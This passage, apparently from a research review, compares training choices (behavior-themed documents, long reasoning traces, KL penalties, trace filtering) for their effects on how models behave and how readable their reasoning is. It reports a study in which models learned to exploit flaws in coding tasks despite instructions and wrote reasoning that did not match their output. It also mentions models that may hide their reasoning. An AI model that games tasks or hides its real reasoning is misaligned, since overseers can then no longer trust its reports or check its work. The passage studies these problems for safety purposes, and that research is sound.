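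On multiple-choice questions like the scenarios in the documents, the models scored in the expected order, with the one trained on good behavior highest. The gap was smaller on questions drawn from a safety textbook. In realistic conversations, the model trained on good behavior and the one trained on bad behavior mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. On agentic tasks, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly. Outside the setting of the documents, further reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the choice of documents.

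This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to fix a model's character with a batch of documents, but it may not hold for legibility, which the researchers did not measure. Reinforcement learning on mathematics seldom requires a model to choose between good and bad conduct, but it uses written reasoning on nearly every problem. That could strengthen an existing readable style or erode it faster. The amount of text also matters, and Olmo 3's midtraining included about 24 times as many tokens of synthetic thinking text as either set of documents here.

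Akter and colleagues found that some effects of early reasoning data last, but they measured accuracy and used about 200 billion tokens of such data.

A developer could try to make early habits last by using a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. The penalty preserved some variety of formats in *Echo Chamber*, but it may make reasoning less faithful. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, compared two runs in which models learned to exploit flaws in coding tasks despite instructions not to. The model trained with the penalty wrote reasoning that did not match its output, while the model trained without it wrote faithful reasoning. Perhaps the penalty preserved the original model's well-behaved reasoning while the reward changed the code. With only two runs, the difference could also be chance.

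### Comparing the options

The table lists a developer's main choices, including some from earlier sections. Most of the evidence concerns accuracy or comes from small models, so the expected effects on readable reasoning are partly guesses.

| Choice | Expected effect | Type of evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid cutting documents unnecessarily | Fewer claims that contradict the prompt or lack support; effect on written reasoning unknown | Pretraining experiments on models of up to 13 billion parameters | Almost none: at most 0.01% more training sequences |
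| Add long traces in midtraining | Longer reasoning and often better accuracy | Controlled experiments, mostly on mathematics | Less stable reinforcement learning; risk of copying the source model's habits |
| Remove traces with wrong steps and right answers | Answers that depend more on the written steps | Small models trained on artificial arithmetic | Checking every step, not just the answer |
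| Filter out garbled or mixed-language traces | Reasoning that is easier to read | DeepSeek's account, without a separate test of the filter | Fewer traces; may select for silence if the filter also judges quality |
| Reward consistent language | Fewer switches between languages | A comparison on one 7-billion-parameter model | Slightly lower coding scores |
| Keep detail and self-correction in traces | More checking and higher accuracy | One 8-billion-parameter model, in Polish | More than five times as many tokens as summaries |
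| Avoid traces from models that may hide their reasoning | Less inherited concealment | Argument only | Fewer traces, perhaps from weaker models |
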